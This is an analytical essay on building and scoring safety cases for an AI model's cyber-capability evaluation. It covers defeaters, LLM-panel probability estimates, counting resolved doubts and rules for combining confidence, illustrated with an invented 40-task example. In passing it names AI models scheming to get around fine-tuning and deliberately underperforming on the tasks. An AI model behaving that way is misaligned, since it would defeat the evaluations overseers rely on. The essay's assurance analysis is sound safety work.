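For H1, the developer can base the estimate on published audits. At the 15.3% error rate that Dong and colleagues found for failure verdicts, about five of the 34 would be wrong, enough to defeat the argument. Somebody could reread all 34 transcripts in a few days, so the developer has no good reason not to check them.

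The developer can also close the other harness gaps with more checking. Even if the logs are gone, the developer can usually run the 40 tasks again.

More checking of this kind does not narrow the validity gaps, because the transcripts contain no novices. Closing V2 requires a different study, a trial with about 470 people by the earlier calculation. That trial would support G2 directly, so this model's safety case would no longer need the 40 tasks. The tasks would be useful for later models only if the developer also closed V3 by running trials with several models.

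The alternative is to narrow the claim. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, give the example of a system that sometimes fails in the cold. Its makers can fix it, or they can tell users not to run it below freezing and claim only that it works above that temperature. The cyber developer could likewise claim only that the model gives novices little help with finding and exploiting software weaknesses, which would take V1 out of the claim. But unlike users, who can follow a temperature limit, attackers will not keep to the steps the developer tested, so the release would still need a separate argument about the other steps, perhaps one based on safeguards.

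### Three kinds of defeater

Authors can also record doubts as defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim could be wrong. If the recorded deficit is "nobody has run the reference solutions", a defeater that might be true is "four of the target machines are broken". An investigator who reads the defeater knows what to look for.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein distinguish three kinds. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, illustrates them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

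| Kind | What it attacks | Tweety | Cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin. | In a trial, the model raised novices' success by nine percentage points. |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat. | The grader rejected five correct flags. |
| Undercutting | The inference | Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a juvenile. | A model can fail the tasks and still be a great help to a novice. |

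Doubts about the harness are mostly undermining. The 2012 report's typical examples include a test oracle that judges results wrongly and results from a different version of the system. Doubts about validity are mostly undercutting, because they concern the step from the score to the risk. A rebutting defeater can succeed without showing which of the two claims is false. For example, G2 follows from G3 (the model solves fewer than 10 tasks) and G4, so a trial that refutes G2 proves that G3 or G4 is false. If reviewers have already confirmed the score of 6, G4 is false.

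These labels depend on which claim the author is considering. The five rejected flags undermine the evaluation report, but they rebut G3. Finding that a model scores 8 and helps novices a great deal undercuts the inference from G3 to G2, but it rebuts G4 once the author has written G4 as a goal. Researchers also use the labels differently. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test oracle that engineers evaluated only on an earlier version of the system. They call this undercutting, but Goodenough and his colleagues would probably call it undermining. The author should therefore write out in the register which of the two claims each doubt threatens.

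### Estimates from a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability that each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is true. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 professional roles such as economist or technology futurist. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate was an average weighted toward copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

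The panel estimated a 66% probability that evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks and a 68% probability that aggregate scores miss a model's real capabilities. Both are doubts about whether the score measures the risk. The panel gave 19% to the possibility that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, and between 62% and 73% to each of the other five defeaters. None of the eight defeaters is about a faulty harness, because the template includes no claim that the harness works.

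To test the method, Barrett and colleagues gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's users, meaning that its probabilities matched more closely how often events happened. They attribute this to the panel's less extreme probabilities. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, since one who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen.

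Success on Metaculus is also weak evidence that the panel can judge defeaters. Metaculus questions come with a date and a rule for settling them, but nobody has said what would settle whether "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure". The answer depends on who chose the tasks and what they stood to gain, which a template cannot specify. When the researchers ran the procedure ten times, the figure for biased tasks had a standard deviation of only 4 points. This shows that the method is repeatable, but it could still be inaccurate, because fifty copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

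Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts, and they expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts. The 66% is a good reason to ask who chose the 40 tasks, but it is too unreliable to use as the probability that this developer chose them badly.

### Which doubt to tackle first

Barrett and colleagues also propose an order for investigating defeaters. Doubts that threaten a step of reasoning come first, followed by those that would force the widest changes if they turned out to be true. A score ranks the rest:

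score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt will prove justified, and impact is how much refuting the doubt would raise confidence in the top claim. Effort is a relative estimate between 0 and 1, and the team sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance.

Their example compares two doubts about monitoring after release. One is that new kinds of attack may go unnoticed for weeks, and the other is that managers may not follow the shutdown procedure. With all weights at 1 and invented inputs, the scores are

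(0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.38

(0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85

so the team should investigate the unnoticed attacks first. The impact hardly affects this result. Setting both impacts to zero gives 1.25 and 0.81, which leaves the order unchanged. The paper points out that the impacts are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and recommends checking how far the result depends on the weights.

The score ranks doubts higher when they take little effort to settle, and in the cyber evaluation those are doubts about the harness. Suppose the doubt about rejected flags has a probability of 0.3, an impact of 0.2 and an effort of 0.1, which gives a score of 5.0. The doubt about novices has 0.5, 0.3 and 1, which gives 0.8. A team that used only the score could work through dozens of harness doubts before recruiting any novices. The first two rules prevent this, because the doubt about novices challenges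 the inference from solving puzzles to carrying out break-ins, and the developer would need a new argument if the doubt proved justified. In practice, the developer can start planning the trial with novices, which takes months, and regrade the transcripts in the meantime.

The method assumes that the doubts are independent, which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. For example, rereading the 34 failures would show both whether the grader rejected correct flags and whether the model refused to try, so a team that has investigated one doubt needs almost no extra work to investigate the other.

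### Counting the doubts that remain

Some engineers measure confidence in a claim by counting resolved doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed this method, called *eliminative argumentation*, from ideas of Francis Bacon and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Confidence grows as people find reasons to doubt the claim and remove them. If an author has identified n doubts and resolved i of them, the confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". Goodenough and colleagues stress that this is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true.

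An advantage of this count is that repetition alone does not increase it. Goodenough and colleagues give no extra credit for 30,000 successful tests if 15,000 are enough to remove a doubt. A second regrading of the same transcripts would not raise the count either.

A count of resolved doubts can mislead when it pools doubts of different kinds. In the 2012 report's example, a test runs three of a program's four blocks of code without a failure. This resolves three of the four doubts about errors in the blocks, and a proof resolves the single doubt about the inference. The three doubts about whether the test can be trusted remain unresolved. The report counts this as 4 of 8 doubts resolved, but three of those four depend on the test and would be open again if the test oracle were wrong.

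Suppose the developer records 40 harness doubts for the cyber evaluation, one for each task (that the harness misgraded it), and six validity doubts in total. Regrading resolves all 40 harness doubts, and other work resolves two of the validity doubts, so 42 of the 46 doubts are resolved. Someone who ignores the warning about fractions will read this as 91%, although four of the six validity doubts are still open.

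The pooled figure would still be 87% if no validity doubts were resolved. The developer could also split each harness doubt in two, one about the target machine and one about the grade. Resolving all 80 would bring the number of resolved doubts to 82 out of 86, or 95%, without anyone learning more about how the 40 tasks relate to real attacks.

Goodenough and his colleagues acknowledge that the count depends on how an author divides up the argument. In the program example, the same test resolves three of four doubts if the author counts blocks of code and one of two if the author counts paths through the program, so one doubt remains either way. They therefore advise paying more attention to the doubts still open than to the total.

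Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, raises the more basic objection that Cohen's numbers were ranks. Cohen ordered tests by importance, with each test including all the earlier ones, so a hypothesis that passed the third test had withstood more testing than one that passed only the second. Adding such ranks makes no more sense than adding a runner's second place in one race to a third place in another. Cohen considered counting tests but rejected the idea, partly because one test can matter much more than another.

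The simplest fix is to report two counts, 40 out of 40 for the harness and 2 out of 6 for validity. Graydon similarly suggests grading each step in a chain of reasoning separately. One case is then at least as well supported as another only if its grade is at least as high at every step, and both must be graded on the same questions in the same order. Under a rule like this, good results for the harness cannot raise the grade for validity.

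Separate counts still treat all doubts of one kind as equal. The two resolved validity doubts might be that refusals lowered the score and that the model misunderstood the instructions, while the open ones include V2 and V3. If the developer resolved everything except V2, the count would rise to 5 out of 6, but nobody would have seen a novice use the model. *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence in such arguments, treats belief in a defeater as a matter of degree, which allows finer distinctions than a count. Somebody still has to judge how credible each defeater is, so it is safer to print the open doubts by name next to the two counts.

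Practitioners seem to prefer words to numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with experience of real cases. The interviewees most commonly used reviews, defeaters and checklists, and had concerns about quantitative methods. The paper also describes a disagreement over whether an argument deserves some credit for surviving a defeater, or whether resolving the defeater only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised the doubt. If it only returns the argument to where it stood, the 40 resolved harness doubts add nothing to confidence, and only the four open doubts matter.

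Assurance 2.0 is stricter and does not use the count. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) says that a single uninvestigated defeater leaves the claim it targets, and every claim above it, unsupported. If the doubt proves justified, the author has to change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the doubt as a residual risk and explain why it is insignificant. The cyber case would therefore remain unsupported with 42 of 46 doubts resolved. To close it without a trial or a new argument, the developer would have to argue that observing novices use the model hardly matters, even though the safety case is about how much the model helps them.

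## Combining confidence in the two claims

A safety case author who cannot resolve every doubt may want to express their remaining confidence as a number. Barrett and colleagues compare such numbers to weather forecasting. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in the next one.

Let v be the confidence in the harness claim and c the confidence in the validity claim. For the invented cyber evaluation, suppose reviewers assign v = 0.90 and c = 0.60. More regrading then raises v to 0.99, while c stays the same. The rule that combines the two numbers determines how much this should raise confidence in the conclusion.

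### When the conclusion needs both claims

The argument works only if the harness produced the specified score and that score supports the conclusion about novices. Reviewers therefore need the probability that both claims are true. If the claims are independent, so that learning about one would not change anybody's confidence in the other, this is the product:

P(both true) = v × c

The regrading raises the product from 0.54 to 0.594.

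The claims may not be independent. If the same hurried team wrote the harness and chose the tasks, a bug in the harness is a reason to suspect the tasks too. Even then, v and c limit the answer. The argument fails if at least one claim is false, and the probability of that cannot exceed the two doubts added together:

P(at least one false) ≤ (1 − v) + (1 − c)

Subtracting each side from 1 gives a lower bound:

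P(both true) ≥ v + c − 1

This is the *sum-of-doubts* bound, which Assurance 2.0 offers alongside the product. It holds whether or not the doubts are independent, and it is exact when the two claims cannot both be false. Barrett and colleagues instead describe the bound as exact when the doubts are independent, and list independence among its assumptions. But two independent doubts can both be justified, and adding them counts that case twice. With v = 0.90 and c = 0.60, the doubts add up to 0.50, but if they are independent, the probability that at least one is justified is 0.46.

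There is also a ceiling, because both claims cannot be true more often than either one is:

P(both true) ≤ min(v, c)

The table compares these results with an equal-weight average, (v + c) ÷ 2. The last column shows a perfect harness running tasks that certainly do not measure the risk.

| Rule | v = 0.90, c = 0.60 | v = 0.99, c = 0.60 | v = 1, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, v + c − 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0 |
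| Product, v × c | 0.54 | 0.594 | 0 |
| Ceiling, min(v, c) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.75 | 0.795 | 0.50 |

If the release committee requires a confidence of 0.75, only the average passes. Under the other rules, more work on the harness cannot raise the result above 0.60. The average also gives a confidence of 0.50 to an argument that has certainly failed.

The product of the two confidences shows where further work would help most. With confidence v = 0.90 in the harness and c = 0.60 in the validity claim, an extra percentage point on the validity claim adds 0.9 points to the product, while an extra point on the harness adds 0.6.

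One advantage of the lower bound is that it does not depend on which claim a doubt counts against. Suppose 0.05 of the doubt about the harness concerns a grading rule, and the developer rewrites the specification so that this doubt counts against validity instead. If the doubts don't overlap, v rises to 0.95 and c falls to 0.55. The lower bound stays at 0.50, but the product drops from 0.54 to about 0.52, even though the evaluation is the same.

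All of these figures describe how well the argument supports its conclusion, not how likely the model is to be harmless.

### Averaging a proof with a specification

The closest published case comes from aviation. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli consider whether the autopilot of an experimental unmanned NASA aircraft correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. One doubt is whether the specification is right, since it could contain the wrong formula or an inaccurate calibration constant. Another is whether the code follows the specification, which the engineers address with a proof generated by a verification tool. The proof corresponds to the evidence for the harness claim, and the correctness of the specification corresponds to the validity claim.

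They combine these doubts in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which. The analyst supplies probabilities for the nodes at the edge and a rule for calculating each of the others. In this network, "Computation Correct" depends on "Specification Correct" and "Proof Correct". If Cs and Cp are the confidence in the specification and the proof, the expected confidence in the computation is

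(100 × Cp + 100 × Cs) ÷ 200

which is an equal-weight average. Suppose the proof is certainly correct and the formula certainly wrong. The average is 0.5, which counts as "medium" on their five-level scale, although a program that faithfully implements the wrong formula will calculate the wrong angle. On the same scale, the cyber evaluation after regrading would rate "high" by the average (0.795) and "medium" by the product (0.594).

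Denney and colleagues say the weights express how much each source of doubt matters to overall confidence. But the autopilot needs both the proof and the specification to be right. Averaging would make sense if they were two noisy measurements of the same thing, such as two reviewers' marks for one document. Denney and colleagues present their numbers as an addition to the written argument, so a reader could still notice the problem there.

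### Counterexamples to twelve methods

Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed this method and eleven others in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five of the twelve use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or close relatives of it, and one uses weighted averages alone.

Dempster–Shafer theory divides belief about a claim into three parts that add up to 1: belief that it is true, belief that it is false, and belief not committed either way. This distinguishes strong evidence on both sides from no evidence at all, whereas a probability of 0.5 could mean either. The analyst still has to choose a rule for combining claims, as with a Bayesian network.

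For each method, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published example and then changed it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They kept the original weights and rules where possible, so that the method's defenders could not blame an implausible result on choices the pair had made. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Two of the remaining three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and they could not turn the third's example into a fair test.

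With six of the methods, good evidence for one claim could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. The table gives a case for four of these methods, those of Denney and colleagues, Ayoub and colleagues, Yamamoto, and Zeng and colleagues.

| Method | Change to the example | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Denney: weighted average in a Bayesian network | A sensor that the autopilot needs is known to fail too often. | Falls from "high" to "medium" |
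| Ayoub: Dempster–Shafer, averaging over hazards | The proof for one of 21 hazards is worthless. | Falls from 0.801 to 0.765 |
| Yamamoto: weighted average from −2 to 2 | The responsible engineer thinks one of ten hazards is probably not under control. | Falls from 2.00 to 1.85 |
| Zeng: Dempster–Shafer with weights | Confidence in one of four safety requirements is very low. | Stays "very high" |

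In the Ayoub case, somebody had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover, so the proof did not show what it was meant to. This resembles a validity fault, but it hardly affects the average, which is taken over 21 hazards.

Averages also depend on how the author divides up the argument. In Yamamoto's method, merging nine of the ten hazards into one lowers the result from 1.85 to 1.25, although the system and the evidence are the same. Graydon and Holloway report an even larger effect for Ayoub's method, a drop from 0.765 to 0.079 when 19 hazards are merged into one. The 0.079 appears to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. Dividing by three gives 0.555. With that figure, confidence still depends on an arbitrary choice, but the argument would not go from acceptable to unacceptable, contrary to Graydon and Holloway's conclusion.

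Someone writing a cyber safety case could exploit this unintentionally. The expanded template splits the harness claim into five parts. If each part has a confidence of 0.99 and validity has 0.60, the average of the six figures is 0.925, but their product is 0.57. The average rises when the writer describes the harness in more detail, as a pooled count of resolved doubts does.

Some rules let one claim compensate for another even more than averaging does. Dempster's rule combines independent items of evidence for the same claim. If one item gives it 0.90 support and another gives it 0.60, with the rest of the belief uncommitted, the result is

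1 − (0.10 × 0.40) = 0.96

This is reasonable when either item alone would establish the claim. Bayesian networks have a similar rule, called *noisy-or*. Using it for the harness and validity claims would be a serious mistake, because the conclusion needs both. A reviewer who knows only that a safety case uses Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory should therefore ask which rule joins the two claims.

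Even a suitable rule for combining independent evidence can mislead when the evidence conflicts. Using a method by Duan and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway combined a proof that the software was correct (95% belief) with a failed test (95% disbelief). The result was 49% belief and 49% disbelief. Adding a weak code inspection changed the result to 51% belief and 47% disbelief. Engineers should find out why the test failed rather than let other evidence outweigh it.

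Other counterexamples concern the inputs. Nair and colleagues split confidence in evidence into trustworthiness and appropriateness, much as Hawkins and colleagues do. Their method scores the trustworthiness of a list of hazards partly by asking whether there is information about the competence of the people who made it. Graydon and Holloway imagine a list made by two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. Because that history is documented, the answer to the question is "absolutely", and the list can receive a very high score. The checklist itself has a validity problem, because it measures whether records exist instead of whether the engineers are competent.

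Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on any of the twelve methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system until there is strong evidence that the method's results are trustworthy. They claim that these uses of probability theory and Dempster–Shafer theory are unproven, not that the theories are wrong. Only two of the methods had been evaluated empirically. For one, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. For the other, researchers compared the method's results with the judgements of 31 master's students, but they used the same data to tune the method and to test it.

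A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, and better rules may avoid the known failures. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) derives a model from formal definitions of what it means for a conclusion to be true. In scenarios where earlier methods gave unrealistic values, the model gave the results Nešić and colleagues expected. That answers some of the counterexamples, but success in selected scenarios doesn't show that the model's numbers are accurate for real systems.

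### The cost of multiplying

Multiplying confidence in the two claims prevents a strong claim from making up for a weak one, but it can give a good argument a very low rating. Graydon and Holloway show this with a method by Cyra and Górski that multiplies beliefs across hazards. In one example, an assessor is sure that engineers have controlled four of 20 hazards, has very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about the other three. The method gives very low confidence that the system is safe. It gives the same rating to a system with almost no evidence about one hazard and certainty about the rest, so the rating does not distinguish many small doubts from one large one.

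Barrett and colleagues found a similar problem in a small part of the cyber template, which argues that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This part has seven components, and the argument needs all of them. For 95% confidence overall, each component needs about 99.3%. Both rules give almost the same answer:

Product: 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

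Sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.9929

With 100 components, each would need about 99.95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues also tried illustrative figures of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three main claims. The doubts in the whole fragment added up to more than 1, so the lower bound on confidence was negative and they rounded it up to zero.

It would be hard to show that anyone's judgement is this reliable. By the calculation used for the transcript audit, a reviewer would need more than 400 correct judgements in a row to show, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.7%. An auditor could build such a record by grading transcripts. Nobody has a comparable record for claims that a score measures a risk, because the true answers are rarely available.

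Critics can object that multiplying confidences gives a more thorough argument a lower overall confidence. An author who lists seven claims at 0.95 each gets 0.70, while one who makes the same argument with two claims at 0.95 each gets 0.90. A careless author could therefore get a higher figure by leaving out steps.

One reply is that dividing a claim should also divide the doubt about it. If the doubt about the harness is 0.10 and the author splits the claim into five equal parts, each part should carry a doubt of about 0.02. Multiplying the five confidences then gives about 0.904, close to the original 0.90. If the split reveals a doubt that nobody had considered, confidence should fall. Dividing the doubt works only if assessors can express such small differences. Cyra and Górski's scale has no level between "very high confidence" and "for sure", so an assessor cannot give a part much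 less doubt than the whole without claiming certainty.

Barrett and colleagues offer two more replies. Their result applies to independent claims that are all necessary, and an argument might support more confidence if several different sub-arguments backed the same claim. A safety case can also state a probability in the claim itself, for example that the chance of a cyberattack causing more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated level. It may be easier to be confident in such a modest claim than in a claim that there is no unacceptable risk.

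None of these replies helps the cyber evaluation much, because its result is low even with only two claims. Low confidence in validity alone keeps the result at or below 0.60. With v = 0.99, the developer would need c to be about 0.96 to reach 95% overall.

### Soundness before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby first make a yes-or-no judgement about whether the case is *sound*, rather than letting a calculation decide whether the argument is good enough. Every reasoning step must hold as a matter of logic, and the evidence for each basic claim must be weighty enough to pass a threshold. They calculate probabilities only for cases that pass, mainly to assess residual doubts and, for less critical systems, to decide how much confidence is worth paying for.

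In the cyber evaluation, the conclusion depends on G4, the claim that low-scoring models give novices little help. If nobody has supported G4, the conclusion is unsupported whether v is 0.90, 0.99 or 1, and there is no need yet to choose between a product and an average.

The developer has one expert's opinion that the tasks look realistic, and someone must decide whether that passes the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby use *confirmation measures* to quantify how much the evidence changes confidence in a claim. Suppose the expert would call 80% of valid sets of tasks realistic, but also 60% of invalid ones. The opinion then multiplies the odds of validity by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. If reviewers started with a confidence of 0.53, the opinion raises it only to 0.60. Most of c would then come from what the reviewers believed beforehand, which a reader can't tell from the 0.60 alone.

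Reviewers may disagree about the threshold for a yes-or-no judgement, and the judgement doesn't distinguish a case just above the threshold from one far above it. But the choice of threshold is unlikely to matter for this evaluation. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision to deploy, and a 40% doubt about whether the test measures the risk is clearly such a doubt.

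*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) builds on this approach. Each claim is true, false or uncertain. Assessors may call a basic claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, or if they can safely treat it as an assumption, for example because they can control it. A higher claim takes the value of the argument beneath it if the justification for the step between them is true. Otherwise, the higher claim is uncertain.

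Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of structures. The developers want to claim that it is as good as an expert inspecting the structure up close. They have strong evidence that it finds as many cracks as experts do in a set of test images. But experts might find more cracks in person than in pictures, so the top claim is uncertain. More testing on the same images would not change that. In the cyber evaluation, the conclusion would likewise remain uncertain until G4 has enough support, even if everyone accepted a score of 6.

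The rule can give the wrong answer when the measured claim is false. If the cyber model solved 11 tasks and G4 were true, the claim that the model gives novices little help would be false under the rule. But G4 means only that low-scoring models are safe, not that high-scoring ones are dangerous, so that claim should still be "uncertain". The rule suits the crack detector better, because the test and the conclusion both compare it with experts.

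Hafver and colleagues also give a version with probabilities, in which A is the argument beneath the claim, B is the justification and C is the higher claim:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

The 0.5 represents complete ignorance. With P(A) = 0.99 and P(B) = 0.60, the result is 0.794, almost the same as the average and above a threshold of 0.75. But only 0.594 of it comes from the evaluation, and the other 0.20 comes from assuming even odds when the justification fails. If even odds were a reasonable starting point, 0.794 may be a fair estimate of the probability that the model is harmless, but it overstates how much of that confidence the evaluation provides. Hafver and colleagues warn against the probability version because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested their method on real cases.

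### What practitioners think of the numbers

Few people who work on safety cases use these calculations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods and one had a positive opinion. Two had no opinion because they did not know the methods, and three gave unclear answers.

Several interviewees doubted that the methods produce trustworthy results, and some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Engineers trust numbers in other parts of their work, so managers may trust these too. Another concern was that people who understand their evidence well may still be unable to turn it into a reliable probability. Ten of the 19 interviewees said the results were hard to interpret. For example, it is unclear whether 0.82 is enough to deploy a system, or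 what a rise to 0.87 would mean.

The one supporter found Bayesian methods useful for drawing out experts' opinions. This practitioner gives experts a starting estimate, which may be wrong, and asks them to revise it based on the evidence. For the cyber evaluation, a reviewer might propose c = 0.60 and ask security experts what would make them raise or lower it. Their reasons could be useful even if nobody trusted the final figure.

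The interviews record what practitioners believe and don't measure how accurate the methods are. Diemert and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and 11 of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had never used one on a real system. Some of the criticism may therefore reflect unfamiliarity, although it matches what Graydon and Holloway found by testing the calculations.

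One interviewee imagined telling a regulator that a system was safe with 86% confidence, and expected the regulator to ask how the company had proved it. A developer who reports only an average of 0.795 for the cyber evaluation would have to explain where the figure came from. If the developer instead reported v = 0.99 and c = 0.60 separately, and required each to meet the threshold, the regulator would be directed to ask about the choice of tasks.

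## Whether a well-checked harness can make up for a doubtful measure

A developer who reports a confidence of 0.99 in the harness and 0.60 in validity may hope that the higher number makes up for the lower. Strong evidence for one claim can *offset* weakness in another by reducing the doubt that the weakness leaves in the conclusion. It can also *mask* the weakness, making it harder to see while the doubt remains.

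These figures measure the strength of the argument, but a release committee mainly wants to know how likely the model is to be dangerous. Calculating that probability shows how much each kind of evidence matters.

### How much a perfect harness would help

Before anyone runs the invented cyber evaluation, suppose reviewers see a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it would help novices more than the developer's limit allows. They also assume that:

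- If both claims hold, a dangerous model has a 5% chance of scoring below 10, and a harmless model has a 95% chance.
- If either claim fails, the score has nothing to do with the danger, and every model has a 70% chance of scoring below 10.
- The two claims are independent of each other and of whether the model is dangerous.

With v = 0.90 for the harness and c = 0.60 for validity, both claims hold with probability 0.54. The chance of a low score is then

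dangerous model: 0.54 × 0.05 + 0.46 × 0.7 = 0.349

harmless model: 0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.7 = 0.835

and the chance that a model with a low score is dangerous is

0.3 × 0.349 ÷ (0.3 × 0.349 + 0.7 × 0.835) ≈ 15.2%

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Harness (v) | Validity (c) | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 15.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 13.7% |
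| 1 | 0.60 | 13.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2% |

A perfect harness lowers the chance of danger by only 1.7 percentage points. That reduction comes entirely from removing doubt about the harness, so it does not offset the doubt about validity. Raising c to 0.90 without changing the harness halves the chance of danger.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that people need to quantify their confidence in a claim to assess risk properly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a simple formula for doing this:

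risk = P(argument holds) × risk if it holds + P(argument fails) × risk if it fails

The formula explains why the chance of danger stops falling at 13.5%. If both claims hold, a low score reduces the risk to 2.2%. If either fails, the score carries no information and the risk stays at 30%. With a perfect harness and a low score, the probability that the tasks measure the risk is about 0.593, so the result is

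0.593 × 2.2% + 0.407 × 30% ≈ 13.5%

About 12.2 of the 13.5 points come from the possibility that the tasks do not measure the risk, and no check of the harness can remove those points.

The exact floor depends on the invented numbers. If invalid tasks gave a low score 50% of the time instead of 70%, the floor would be about 11%, and at 90% it would be about 15%. But there is a floor whenever the tasks might be invalid and invalid tasks can produce a low score.

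A similar limit applies to reliability testing. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers protection software that handles 4,603 test demands without failing. If the test demands are independent and represent real ones, engineers can be 99% confident that the software fails less than once in a thousand demands. If the engineers are only 99% sure of those assumptions, their doubt about that claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Further tests could bring the doubt close to 1% but no lower, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false. They conclude that there is "a limit to the value of collecting more evidence of the same kind".

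### When a clean check lowers confidence in the tasks

Checking the harness can even reduce confidence in validity. Suppose the developer releases the model after a low score, and novices turn out to gain a great deal from it. Leaving bad luck aside, either the harness was faulty or the tasks did not measure the risk. The probability that at least one claim is false was 0.46, and the probability that the validity claim is false was 0.40, so the tasks are at fault with probability

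0.40 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 87%

If reviewers then clear the harness, this rises to 100%, because no other explanation remains.

This effect also appears before release, more weakly, if the low score is surprising. Suppose the model does so well on other hacking tests that reviewers are 90% sure it is dangerous before it attempts the 40 tasks. When it scores 6, their confidence that the tasks measure the risk should fall from 60% to 30%. If they then check the harness and find nothing wrong, it should fall again, to 23%. When the score is unsurprising, checking the harness barely changes that confidence. If the reviewers had started out 30% sure the model was dangerous, finding nothing wrong with the harness would have lowered their confidence in the tasks only from 59.4% to 59.3%.

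A well-checked harness is not reassuring when a model that is strong elsewhere gets a low score, because making a bug less likely makes other explanations more likely, such as irrelevant tasks, a poor scaffold or deliberate underperformance.

### The case for offsetting

Harness checks make validity studies easier to interpret. Suppose a trial finds that a model with a score of 3 helps novices greatly. If nobody has checked the grader, the developer cannot tell whether the tasks are irrelevant to the risk or the grader rejected seven correct flags. Once reviewers have checked the harness and found it correct, the developer can treat the trial as evidence that the tasks are a poor measure of the risk.

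Grading errors can also hide a real relationship. Suppose the number of tasks that models truly solve has a correlation of 0.8 with experts' ratings of the advice they give. If random grading errors cause half of the variation in reported scores, the developer will see a correlation of only

0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.57

Fixing the grader could reveal the stronger relationship, which would be a good reason to raise c, or it could reveal that the true correlation is 0.1. The repair makes the comparison more informative, but the developer still has to carry out the comparison.

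The two claims may also be linked, because a team that writes careful code may choose tasks carefully too. Suppose reviewers would put c at 0.64 if the harness is found to be correct and at 0.24 if it is not, which still averages 0.60. Confirming that the harness is correct then leaves a 12.4% chance of danger instead of 13.5%. This offset is small, and it assumes that teams that program well also tend to know how novices attack companies, though a given team may not.

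More generally, Hawkins and colleagues accept that other arguments and evidence may make up for a shortfall in one part of a safety argument, if the author justifies this in the overall confidence argument. They also want the author to check whether several lines of argument share the same gap.

In the insulin pump example, tests of the pump can compensate for doubts about its design document because they would expose an error in the document. The cyber developer can likewise ask whether a piece of evidence would probably have come out differently if the tasks did not measure the risk. A trial with novices probably would have come out differently. Regrading the transcripts would give a score of 6 either way, so it cannot compensate for doubts about the tasks.

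### Two legs or two links

Engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, called *legs*, in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. The safety case for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had two legs. A British defense standard suggested combining a logical proof with statistical testing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate how much a second leg adds. In one example, each leg would leave a 10% doubt even if its assumptions were true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. If r is the probability that both legs rest on false assumptions, the doubt left by two legs is at most

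0.1 × (1 − r) + r

This formula cautiously treats two sound legs as no better than one.

| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 0.01, as if independent | 89.1% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.10, always false together | 81% |

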